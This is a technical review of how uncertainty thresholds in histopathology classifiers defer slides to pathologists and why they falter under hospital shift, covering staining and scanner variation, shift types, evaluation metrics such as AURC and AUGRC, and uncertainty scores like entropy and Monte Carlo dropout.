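# Uncertainty thresholds as detectors of unfamiliar slides in clinical histopathology, and why they fail when the hospital changes

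## How hospitals change a slide, and what an uncertainty threshold does

Histopathology is the diagnosis of disease from thin slices of tissue, and nearly every cancer diagnosis involves it. Pathologists traditionally read the slices through a microscope. In a digital laboratory, a scanner turns each glass slide into a whole-slide image, a very large digital picture that software can also analyze. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories, such as metastasis or no metastasis in a lymph node, or two types of lung cancer. It learns the categories from slides that pathologists have already diagnosed.

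Classifiers often do worse on slides from hospitals that were not in their training data. One proposed safeguard is an uncertainty threshold. The classifier returns a prediction only when an uncertainty score computed from its own outputs is low enough, and every other slide goes to a pathologist without one. The rule was originally meant to set aside hard cases. Whether it also sets aside slides that are unfamiliar only because they come from another laboratory depends on how that laboratory changes the image.

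### From tissue to image

Preparation begins with fixation, which stops the tissue from decaying. Laboratories usually soak the sample in formalin and embed it in paraffin wax, or freeze it when a surgeon needs an answer during the operation. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) point out in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that each method leaves its own artefacts. Ice crystals, for example, can leave small holes in frozen tissue. Formalin-fixed samples also differ from one another. Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) write in *Staining normalization in histopathology* that too much or too little fixation changes how the tissue looks, as do the embedding medium and its temperature. The same group had earlier found that changing the fixative alters how well software detects cell nuclei.

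A technician then cuts sections from the wax block. Laboratories choose their own thickness, from 2 to 5 µm, and blade wear, calibration and skill add further variation. Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, isolated the effect of thickness. One technician cut 16 thyroid samples on one machine at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 µm, and all the sections went through a single staining batch and a single scanner. Thicker sections gave darker, blurrier images in which the edges of the nuclei were harder to make out. Half of those thicknesses lie outside routine practice, but even within the routine range, the brightness of the nuclei differed significantly between 3 µm and both 2 and 5 µm.

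An unstained section is almost transparent. Haematoxylin colours the nuclei blue-purple, and eosin colours the cytoplasm and the material between cells pink. The combination, H&E, is the routine stain worldwide, but its manufacturer, recipe and staining time vary. Khan and colleagues studied this variation using slides from a quality-assessment programme, which had sent 66 laboratories in 11 countries unstained 3 µm sections of skin, kidney and colon from the same tissue blocks. Each laboratory applied its everyday stain, and one scanner digitised the results. The colours varied drastically, and some slides were overstained, understained or patchy. Because the tissue, thickness and scanner were held constant, staining is almost the only possible explanation for these differences.

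Stains also drift within a laboratory. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* describes an experiment in which Gray and colleagues stained the same tissue repeatedly. The ratio of haematoxylin to eosin differed by 0.47% on average between sections from the same day and by 8.32% between sections from different days. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* lists several likely causes, including solutions that degrade in storage and pathologists who prefer a different balance of the two dyes. Stain differences can greatly affect software. When Bautista and colleagues sorted H&E images into nuclei, cytoplasm, red blood cells and background, correcting the stain raised their accuracy on cytoplasm from 62% to 97%.

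The last source of variation is the scanner. *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* shows this with a public dataset, MITOS-ATYPIA-14, in which two scanners digitised the same glass slides. The Aperio images have a pink cast and the Hamamatsu images a purple one. Scanners also differ in resolution and calibration, and image compression can leave artefacts. In *Accuracy of whole slide image based image analysis is adversely affected*, Shaker, Sardana and colleagues (2022) list the age of the stained slide and of the paraffin block among the factors that lower the accuracy of image analysis.

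Patients also differ between hospitals. Howard and colleagues compared the hospitals that had supplied slides to a large American collection and found that tumour stage varied by hospital in all six cancers they examined. Some of the differences between hospitals' slides are therefore biological. Together, the technical and biological differences are large enough for a network to recognise the hospital from the image. The experiments on thickness and staining varied one step at a time, but a new hospital usually changes several at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a classifier's errors.

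### From image to answer

Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) estimate in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* that a whole-slide image holds around 10 gigapixels. That is far more than an ordinary image network can process at once, so the software cuts the image into small squares, or tiles, and discards those that show only glass. The lung-cancer classifier in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, by Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), follows this usual method with tiles 302 µm wide. The median slide gave 1,181 tiles in one of its two outside test sets and 2,299 in the other.

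For each tile the network produces one raw score per category, zₖ for category k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the categories. With two categories and raw scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities come out at 0.88 and 0.12. They always add up to 1 over the categories the network knows. A network that knows only adenocarcinoma (a cancer of gland-forming cells) and squamous cell carcinoma (a cancer of flat, skin-like cells) must therefore divide the whole probability between those two, even when the tile shows a sarcoma or an ink mark.

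The remaining step, aggregation, combines the tile probabilities into one for the slide. Dolezal and colleagues average them in their standard models. Averaging is reasonable when the tumour fills much of the tissue, but it can fail badly in a lymph node, where the smallest deposits of cancer are single cells or clusters no more than 0.2 mm across and can fit inside one tile. If one tile has probability 1 and a thousand others have probability 0, the average is about 0.001. Lymph-node systems need another rule, such as taking the most suspicious tile or measuring the largest suspicious region.

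Some studies avoid the problem by evaluating classifiers only on tiles. *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?* (Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues, 2020) and *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2022) both do this for lymph-node classifiers. A clinic would care about the error rate per slide or per patient, and an error rate per tile does not translate directly into either.

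### The threshold rule

Let x be a tile or a slide and u(x) its uncertainty score, a number meant to be higher when the classifier is less sure. Let t be the cut-off, also called the threshold. The rule is:

answer if u(x) < t; otherwise defer to a pathologist.

The simplest score is 1 minus the largest softmax probability. The tile above, with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, would score 0.12. A cut-off of 0.2 would accept it but defer a tile with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The rule is appealing largely because it requires neither a diagnosis for the new slide nor knowledge of where the slide came from.

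Dolezal and colleagues apply the rule twice, first to tiles and then to slides. They run the network 30 times on each tile with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and take the standard deviation of the 30 outputs as the tile's uncertainty. They discard tiles at or above a first cut-off, then average the uncertainty of the remaining tiles to get the slide's score, which they compare with a second cut-off. If most of a slide's tiles are discarded, its score depends only on the few that remain.

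Some slides are ambiguous to any reader. Lung tumours, for example, can be so hard to classify on H&E that guidelines recommend further stains to tell adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma. A good uncertainty score should be high on such slides. The larger hope is that it will also be high on slides unlike anything in the training data, so that a single cut-off catches both kinds. Thagaard and colleagues described the aim as estimating uncertainty "so we know when to trust the model", and they were thinking of test slides that differ sharply from the training set.

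A network could plausibly be less certain about unfamiliar slides, because training directly pushes it towards firm answers only on images like those it has seen. On a strange image, the probabilities might then land somewhere in the middle, or repeated runs might disagree. But ordinary training does not require either outcome, and a network can also give firm answers on images very different from the ones that justified them.

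### Three kinds of unfamiliar slide

A slide can be unfamiliar in several ways, and the threshold may not behave the same way for each. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues, 2023) gives formal definitions. Covariate shift means that the distribution of images, X, differs between training and use, P_train(X) ≠ P_use(X). As used here, the term also requires that the possible values of the diagnosis, Y, stay the same. Scanning the same slides on a second machine is the purest case, because it may change every pixel without changing any correct diagnosis.

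An unseen diagnosis is a disease or tissue that is not among the classifier's categories. Jahanifar and colleagues describe this as a difference in the set of labels, and detecting such cases is called open-set recognition. In a realistic example, Thagaard and colleagues trained networks to find breast adenocarcinoma in lymph nodes, then showed them lymph nodes containing squamous cell carcinoma from the head and neck. Lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, would be another case in the same organ. Dolezal and colleagues gave their lung classifier 4,015 slides of tumours that were neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous cell carcinoma, so none of its possible answers could be right. The uncertainty threshold deferred 78.5% of the slides, and the classifier mislabelled the other 862.

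Hospital shift is a change in the data that arises because the slides come from a different hospital, with its own preparation, staining, scanner or patients. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues studied one by training on slides from two Dutch hospitals and testing on 114 slides from a Swedish centre. Hospital shift nearly always brings covariate shift. The proportions of the diagnoses may also differ, which Jahanifar and colleagues call prior shift, or the local pathologists may label borderline cases differently. A new hospital may also send slides showing a disease that was absent from the classifier's training data.

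"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) means not drawn from the distribution of the training data, but researchers differ on which slides count. Thagaard and colleagues classify slides from a new hospital as "in-distribution shift" and reserve "out-of-distribution" for the squamous carcinomas. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues call the Swedish slides "out-of-domain". Dolezal and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for adenocarcinomas from organs other than the lung, where the classifier's answer can still be correct. A claim that a score detects OOD slides therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the slides differed through covariate shift or an unseen diagnosis.

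### The slide collections behind the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from a few public collections, and their make-up limits what a test on them can establish.

| Collection | Hospitals | Slide scanners | Content and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | Radboud (Nijmegen) and Utrecht university medical centres | 3DHistech at Radboud, Hamamatsu at Utrecht | 399 lymph-node slides; find breast cancer metastases |
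| CAMELYON17 | The same two, plus Canisius-Wilhelmina (Nijmegen), Rijnstate (Arnhem) and LabPON (Hengelo) | 3DHistech for Radboud, Canisius-Wilhelmina and Rijnstate; Hamamatsu for Utrecht; Philips for LabPON | 1,000 lymph-node slides, 200 per centre; grade metastases by size and stage the patient |
| TCGA | More than 140 contributing sites | Vary with the site | Tumour slides from 32 cancer subtypes; many tasks, including lung cancer type |
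| CPTAC (lung) | Several institutions, pooled | Not separated in the lung test discussed here | Adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma of the lung; tell them apart |

In CAMELYON16 each hospital has its own scanner, so a difference between the two hospitals could come from the machine or the laboratory. CAMELYON17 partly separates these causes, because slides from three of its five centres were digitised on the same scanner at Radboud. Differences among those three must come from the tissue, its preparation or the choice of cases. Litjens and colleagues also chose slides to include enough metastases of each size, because most sentinel nodes (the first nodes a tumour drains to) contain none. Cancer is therefore more common in the dataset than in routine work, so moving a classifier from CAMELYON to a clinic involves a prior shift even if the stain and scanner match.

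The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is broader, but its slides are less evenly spread across sites. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) counted 8,579 diagnostic slides from 141 sites, with 24 sites supplying more than 74% of the slides. About 57 sites sent only one type of cancer, which ties the look of their slides to a diagnosis. Dolezal and colleagues trained on 941 TCGA lung slides. They tested on 1,306 slides from the US National Cancer Institute's Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC) and 190 from the Mayo Clinic.

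How much a "new hospital" differs from the training data varies across these studies. CAMELYON16 slides come from two laboratories and two scanners, while TCGA slides include many different stains. Good results at the Mayo Clinic after TCGA training are therefore weaker evidence about a hospital with a truly unusual stain than they may seem. The pooled CPTAC results could also hide a single institution where the threshold did badly.

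## Deciding what the threshold must catch

A laboratory that wants to catch "unfamiliar" slides may be looking for slides from a new source, such as another hospital or scanner, slides with a diagnosis the classifier never learned, or slides the classifier gets wrong, wherever they come from. Researchers often test a score on one of these targets while hoping to learn about another. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object to this habit in out-of-distribution (OOD) research generally. Most of that research aims to catch a classifier's mistakes, but the experiments measure how well a score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

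### Source, diagnosis and error

Whether a slide comes from an unfamiliar source depends on the slide and the training data, not on the classifier's answer. The boundary is vague, however. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this by brightening everyday photographs in three steps, which lowers a classifier's accuracy from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. The images already look different after the first step, but the classifier still gets most of them right, and no obvious rule settles whether they count as out-of-distribution. A laboratory would face the same question about a slide it had stained slightly too long.

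It is easier to tell whether a diagnosis is unseen, though the answer depends on how the classifier's categories are worded. A network with only the categories "breast metastasis" and "normal node" has no correct category for a squamous cell carcinoma in a lymph node, while one with "tumour" and "no tumour" does. Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024), in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, raise a similar difficulty about an earlier study that treated prostate biopsies containing colorectal tissue as OOD. The organs are adjacent, and the extra tissue does not necessarily change the prostate diagnosis. Oh and colleagues would call this covariate shift unless the finding alters the patient's treatment.

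Errors depend on both the classifier and the slide, so retraining the classifier changes which slides it gets wrong. Some errors occur on familiar slides. If a slide's diagnosis was absent from the training data, any diagnosis the classifier gives will be wrong, but it may well classify a slide from a new hospital correctly.

### Perfect for one target, nearly useless for another

Suppose a classifier errs on 40 of 1,000 familiar slides and on 80 of 1,000 slides from a new hospital. A perfect error detector flags exactly those 120 slides. If it were used to detect slides from the new hospital, it would miss 920 of them and wrongly flag 40 familiar ones.

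AUROC answers this by drawing one slide at random from each group. It is the chance that the new-hospital slide has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The detector's score is 1 for a flagged slide and 0 for any other, which gives:

- new slide flagged, familiar slide not: 0.08 × 0.96 = 0.0768
- tie, because the detector flags both or neither: 0.08 × 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.96 = 0.8864
- AUROC = 0.0768 + ½ × 0.8864 = 0.52

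A perfect error detector is therefore barely better than guessing at recognising the hospital. A perfect hospital detector is also only slightly better than guessing at finding errors. It flags all 1,000 new slides, which include 80 of the 120 errors (67%) and 920 of the 1,880 correct answers (49%), so its AUROC for errors is (1 + 0.667 − 0.489) / 2 = 0.59.

| Detector | AUROC for errors | AUROC for the new hospital | Errors it lets through | Correct answers it defers |
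|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect for errors | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect for the hospital | 0.59 | 1.00 | 40 | 920 |

The figure of 0.52 assumes yes-or-no flags. A graded score that ranks every error above every correct answer could have a hospital AUROC anywhere from 0.08 to 0.96, depending on how it orders the slides within each group. So a score's hospital AUROC, whether low or high, does not show whether it finds errors.

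### Should a detector flag every slide from a new hospital?

Oh and colleagues argue that a detector should flag every unseen diagnosis, but that under covariate shift it should flag only the classifier's errors. A classifier can still be right about slides that look different, and developers work hard to improve this ability, called generalisation. A detector that flags every covariate-shifted slide loses the benefit, because it defers the correct answers too. In the example it defers 920 correct answers, and if better training cut the new hospital's errors from 80 to 10, it would defer 990.

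Guérin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about classifiers in general, and add that even a perfect OOD detector lets through every error on familiar inputs. One reviewer of Oh and colleagues questioned the distinction, and thought that withholding some diagnoses from training and then testing on them looked more like a test of generalisation. Oh and colleagues seem to be right on this point, because a classifier cannot generalise to a diagnosis it cannot give.

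There is still good reason to detect covariate shift, because a laboratory may need to know that a slide lies outside the conditions it has validated, even if the answer is right. Validation means measuring the error rate on slides from particular scanners, stains and patients. In the example, the 4% error rate applies only to the familiar hospital, and nobody learns that the new hospital's rate is 8% until pathologists have diagnosed some of its slides. Until then, nobody knows whether the error detector works there either. A laboratory receiving its first slides from a new sender lacks the diagnoses that researchers use to identify errors in a test set.

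*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a similar division in guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, which separates monitoring a system's inputs from monitoring its outputs. Input monitoring checks whether the system is operating in the conditions it was meant for, while uncertainty estimates belong to output monitoring. An aircraft can land safely outside its approved conditions, but the operator would still want to know that it was outside them.

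Oh and colleagues' position holds once a laboratory has tested the classifier on diagnosed slides from the new hospital, found the error rate tolerable, and wants to decide slide by slide which answers to release. Before that test, the reply to their position is stronger. The reply also applies when conditions change without notice, for instance through a bad batch of stain. A laboratory hardly needs a score to tell that slides come from a new hospital, since the sender's name is on the paperwork.

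The reply also calls for decisions about whole batches. If a batch lies outside the validated conditions, it is sensible to stop and check the batch, because deferring only its most uncertain slides would not be enough. Guérin and colleagues define OOD in a way that suits this purpose. They call a set of images OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a limit chosen by the user. The new hospital in the example, with 92% accuracy, would be OOD with a limit of 95% but not with one of 90%. Applying the definition requires some diagnosed slides, and it cannot be used to classify a single slide as OOD.

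### AUROC and the false positive rate

Researchers can compute an AUROC for any of the three targets, so the number means little unless they name the two groups it compares. When the target is errors, the groups are wrong and right answers. Jaeger and colleagues use right answers as the positive group, while *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of risk control in image classification, uses errors. The AUROC is the same either way, as long as researchers also reverse the direction of the score.

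Pooling slides from different hospitals can make the error AUROC misleading. The perfect hospital detector above had an error AUROC of 0.59 on the pooled slides, although its output doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either hospital. It scored 0.09 above chance only because the new hospital has more errors. Computing the error AUROC separately for each hospital avoids this.

The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) measures performance at a single cut-off in the ranking. The researcher sets the cut-off so that 95% of the positive group falls on the correct side, then reports the share of the negative group that falls on the same side. Papers differ in which group they treat as positive, and this changes what FPR95 measures. If unfamiliar slides are positive, it is the share of familiar slides deferred when the rule defers 95% of the unfamiliar ones. If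 familiar slides are positive, it is the share of unfamiliar slides accepted when the rule accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

A detector's FPR95 depends on which slides count as positive. In a test on 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar slides, 90 of the unfamiliar slides might score above every familiar slide and the other 10 below every familiar slide, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. If unfamiliar slides are positive, FPR95 is 100%, because catching 95 of them means flagging every familiar slide too. It is only 10% if familiar slides are positive, because accepting 95 of them also accepts just the 10 low-scoring unfamiliar slides.

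### Calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether stated confidence matches accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N the total. *ShiftGuard* uses 15 bins of equal width. The result depends somewhat on that choice, and overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin can cancel out.

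ECE does not measure whether a score can pick out errors. A classifier that assigns 96% confidence to every familiar slide in the example has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence cannot help a laboratory choose which slides to defer. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a score may also rank every error correctly while its values are badly wrong as probabilities. They argue that a threshold requires only the ranking, because a laboratory can use diagnosed slides to choose the cut-off that gives the coverage or error rate it wants. Calibration matters when a pathologist reads the number itself, or when the laboratory picks a cut-off such as 90% confidence because that number is supposed to be the probability that the classifier is correct.

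### The risk-coverage curve and its area

Selective prediction has its own pair of measures. For a cut-off t:

coverage(t) = accepted cases / all cases

risk(t) = errors among accepted cases / accepted cases

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible cut-off. In the example, the classifier's risk on all 2,000 slides is 6%. The perfect error detector reduces this risk to zero at 94% coverage, while the perfect hospital detector reduces it only to 4%, at 50% coverage.

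The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, and lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues proposed it as the main measure for failure detection because a score's AUROC for detecting errors ignores how many errors the classifier makes. Some methods change the classifier as well as the score, which changes the errors to be detected, so each of these methods is in effect evaluated on its own test set. Such a method could improve its AUROC by adding many errors that are easy to detect.

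A similar effect had appeared in an earlier comparison. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict confidence, had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, at 75.5% against 73.3%. AURC takes both effects into account, and dropout had the better (lower) score, 0.067 against 0.073.

Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), including members of the same group, showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors. Risk is the number of errors divided by the number of accepted cases, which is small when only the most confident answers are accepted. If the single most confident answer among 1,000 is wrong, risk starts at 100% and stays inflated for many cases afterwards. That error adds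 about 11 times as much to AURC as an error ranked 500th.

Traub and colleagues divide by all cases instead, which gives what they call generalised risk: the share of all cases that are both wrong and accepted. The area under this new curve is AUGRC. With it, the most confident error counts only twice as much as the one ranked 500th. For simple right-or-wrong errors,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

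where a is the classifier's accuracy and AUROC is the one for errors. Either a better ranking or a better classifier always improves it.

When Traub and colleagues reran the earlier benchmark with 13 scores, the correction changed the top three on five of six datasets. In one comparison, a method with both lower accuracy and a worse ranking got the better AURC, largely because the other method had made a handful of very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Pathologists disagree about borderline slides, so this weakness of AURC seems particularly relevant to histopathology.

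If errors are scored only as right or wrong, AUGRC counts a missed metastasis the same as a false alarm. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that two systems can have identical AURC even when one makes much more harmful mistakes. The proof applies to any measure that uses only the order of right and wrong answers. The remedy is to weight each kind of error by its severity, which AUGRC allows.

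Published AURC values are also hard to compare. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that its values are slightly larger than another common normalisation would give, and that pooling the results of several training runs gives a different number from averaging them.

### Base accuracy and the prediction rejection ratio

A classifier usually makes more errors at a new hospital, and this alone raises AURC and AUGRC. If the error AUROC is 0.90 at both hospitals in the example, AUGRC is 0.0046 at the familiar one and 0.0106 at the new one. The score ranks errors equally well at both, so the whole difference comes from the classifier's higher error rate.

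Jaeger and colleagues' results on CAMELYON17 tiles show both effects at once. With the largest softmax probability as the confidence score, accuracy fell from 94.0% at familiar hospitals to 73.9% at an unfamiliar one, and AURC rose from 0.010 to 0.143. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of selective prediction in chemistry, uses a relative AURC to take out the effect of accuracy:

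relative AURC = (AURC − AURC_perfect) / (AURC_random − AURC_perfect)

A relative AURC of 0 means a perfect ranking, and 1 means a random one. The CAMELYON17 averages give roughly 0.14 at the familiar hospitals and 0.47 at the unfamiliar one. The ranking got much worse, so the extra errors do not explain the whole rise in AURC. These figures are only a rough guide, because relative AURC still gives too much weight to confident errors.

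The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is another attempt to separate ranking from accuracy. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), by Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, assumes that an expert correctly answers every deferred case. The error rate over the whole set then falls to zero as more cases are deferred, in a straight line if they are deferred at random and as fast as possible if the errors are deferred first. PRR is the area between the random line and the score's curve, divided by the area between the random line and the perfect curve. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one, and negative for one worse than random.

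Oh and colleagues chose PRR because they considered AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) too sensitive to accuracy. The objection is sound for AUPR. With errors as the positive group, a random score gets an AUPR of about 0.04 at the familiar hospital and 0.08 at the new one. It does not distinguish PRR from AUROC, though. The area under the score's curve in PRR is the same quantity as AUGRC, so Traub and colleagues' formula can be substituted into the definition. With error rate e = 1 − a:

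PRR = (e/2 − AUGRC) / (e/2 − e²/2) = 2 × AUROC − 1

When each prediction is scored as either right or wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 always corresponds to a PRR of 0.60. Neither metric depends on the number of errors, so accuracy has to be reported beside them to show how many a clinic would face. Both can still change when a different classifier makes errors that are easier or harder to spot.

### Why a good ranking does not test the cut-off

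AUROC, FPR95, AURC, AUGRC and PRR all depend only on the order of the scores. If every uncertainty score at a new hospital were half what it would have been at the old one, the order would stay the same, and so would all five measures. But with a cut-off of 0.2, a slide that would have scored 0.3 and gone to a pathologist would instead score 0.15 and get the classifier's answer. Jaeger and colleagues found that when cut-offs were chosen on familiar photographs, the error rate on corrupted ones exceeded the target.

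Some measures appear to test a fixed cut-off but recalculate it for each test set. *ShiftGuard*, for example, reports risk at 80% coverage by accepting the most confident 80% of each set. A clinic cannot do this, because it decides on each slide as it arrives. FPR95 has the same problem, since the researcher uses the labels of the test cases to set the cut-off.

A clinic that uses separate scores for errors and unseen diagnoses still has to fix both cut-offs before it sees the slides. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes two such scores, along with a version of AURC that is never worse than the single-score one. That guarantee follows from the definition, because the new measure uses the best pair of cut-offs for the test set, and the options include leaving the second score unused. A direct test would fix both cut-offs in advance, as a clinic must, then report coverage and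 risk at the new hospital together, because a rule that defers nearly everything can have a very low risk.

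## Choosing an uncertainty score

To compute an uncertainty score, a laboratory must choose a way to get one or more predictions for each tile and a formula that reduces them to a single number. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat these choices as largely separate, because the usual formulas work on repeated predictions from almost any source.

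### Scores from one prediction

One minus the largest softmax probability costs nothing beyond the ordinary run of the classifier. Predictive entropy is just as cheap but uses every probability:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one category has all the probability, to log₂ K bits, when K categories share it equally, which is 1 bit for two categories. With three or more categories, entropy and maximum probability can rank predictions differently. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same maximum probability as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits.

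In a tumour-or-normal classifier, both scores depend only on how far the tumour probability lies from 0.5, so they rank tiles in the same order. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues proposed another score with this property, 1 − 2(s̄ − 0.5)², where s̄ is the average tumour probability over repeated predictions. All three scores give the same AUROC when calculated from the same probabilities, so only better predictions can improve it.

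All three scores respond to how close a tile is to the boundary between the categories. A tile unlike anything in the training data gets a high score only if the network happens to place it near that boundary.

### Scores from repeated predictions

Suppose M networks, or M runs of one network, each give a prediction pₘ for the same tile, and let p̄ be the average. Three scores are common:

- predictive entropy = H(p̄)
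- variance = (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)², for the probability of one category, such as tumour
- mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. It is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities, because knowing which one to trust would not reduce that uncertainty.

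Three imaginary tiles, each read by four networks, show how the scores differ:

| Tile | Tumour probabilities | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous tissue | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Networks disagree | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Foreign slide | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

When the networks disagree, each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while their average of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information.

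A cut-off of 0.5 bits on entropy would defer the first two tiles. A cut-off of 0.2 bits on mutual information would defer only the tile on which the networks disagree. It would accept the ambiguous tile, even though the networks' outputs for it favor neither answer. Mutual information alone is therefore risky if the aim is to catch errors.

Both rules accept the foreign tile. The formulas use only the four predictions, which are identical and nearly certain, so none of them can reveal that the tile is strange. An entropy cut-off below 0.08 would defer it, but would also defer every familiar tile with an average confidence of 99% or less. According to Oh and colleagues, both entropy and mutual information can be falsely low far from the training data.

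### Ambiguous tissue and missing training data

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a lung tumour whose type does not show on H&E, and more training data of the same kind cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, as when a tile has a stain the network has never seen, and more data can reduce it. A pathologist can order another stain for the ambiguous tumour, while a run of unfamiliar stains calls for new training slides or a check on the laboratory's process.

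The formulas seem to offer a neat split. Predictive entropy is the total, the average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and mutual information is the epistemic part. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a similar split based on variance:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ

For the tile on which the networks disagree, this gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. The arithmetic is exact in both cases, but there are good reasons to doubt that the two parts measure what their names suggest.

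One problem is that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and its inputs, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention. If the lung classifier also received an image of another stain, much of the "irreducible" ambiguity would disappear. Noisy labels blur the boundary further. *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift* (2023) notes that pathologists often disagree about whole-slide images, which makes the training labels noisy. A more experienced pathologist could resolve some of that noise, but some of it is true ambiguity.

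Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) raise a deeper objection in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The aleatoric part is only the networks' current estimate of how ambiguous the tile is, so it is unreliable if they have learned little about the tissue. Four networks that had learned nothing useful about a foreign tissue might all return 0.5. The formulas would then attribute all the uncertainty to ambiguity and none to lack of knowledge, when the reverse could be true.

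Wimmer and colleagues also show that mutual information is not at its highest under complete ignorance. If every tumour probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, mutual information is about 0.28 bits. It reaches 1 bit if half the models return 0 and the other half return 1, even though that result excludes every value in between. *An Isotropic Approach* adopts the variance split partly to avoid such problems, but variance has this one too. It is 0.08 under complete ignorance and 0.25 when the models are evenly divided between 0 and 1.

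Experiments also give little support to the split. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared the two parts on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard photograph datasets, and found them strongly correlated for most methods. Oh and colleagues' results allow a more direct check in pathology. They withheld some breast and colorectal tissue types from training, then tested whether ensembles of four networks could flag them as unfamiliar. If mutual information isolated missing knowledge, it should have beaten entropy at this task, but it did so in only 7 of 20 comparisons. These covered both tissue datasets, two networks (a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer) and five choices of starting weights, including no pretraining.

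Entropy was also better than mutual information at finding errors on artificially corrupted tiles in all ten combinations that used the transformer. In the best combination, the prediction rejection ratio was 0.75 for entropy and 0.62 for mutual information. The tests used corruptions and withheld classes, so the result may not carry over to a new hospital, but entropy looks like the safer default for a deferral rule.

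### Ways to produce the predictions

*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network, which has random units switched off during training as well as in the repeated runs. The justification is Bayesian. Ideally, a prediction would average over every plausible setting of the network's weights w, given the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, but Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that repeated runs with dropout can approximate it. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues put a single dropout layer just before the raw scores and ran it 50 times per tile. Every run therefore shares the same image features, and the spread across runs reflects only uncertainty about how to combine them. If the features themselves are misleading on a new stain, the runs may still give similar scores.

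With the 30 runs per tile that Dolezal and colleagues used, a slide of 1,181 tiles takes about 35,000 model runs. If dropout is only in the last layer, software can avoid most of this work by computing each tile's features once and repeating only the final step.

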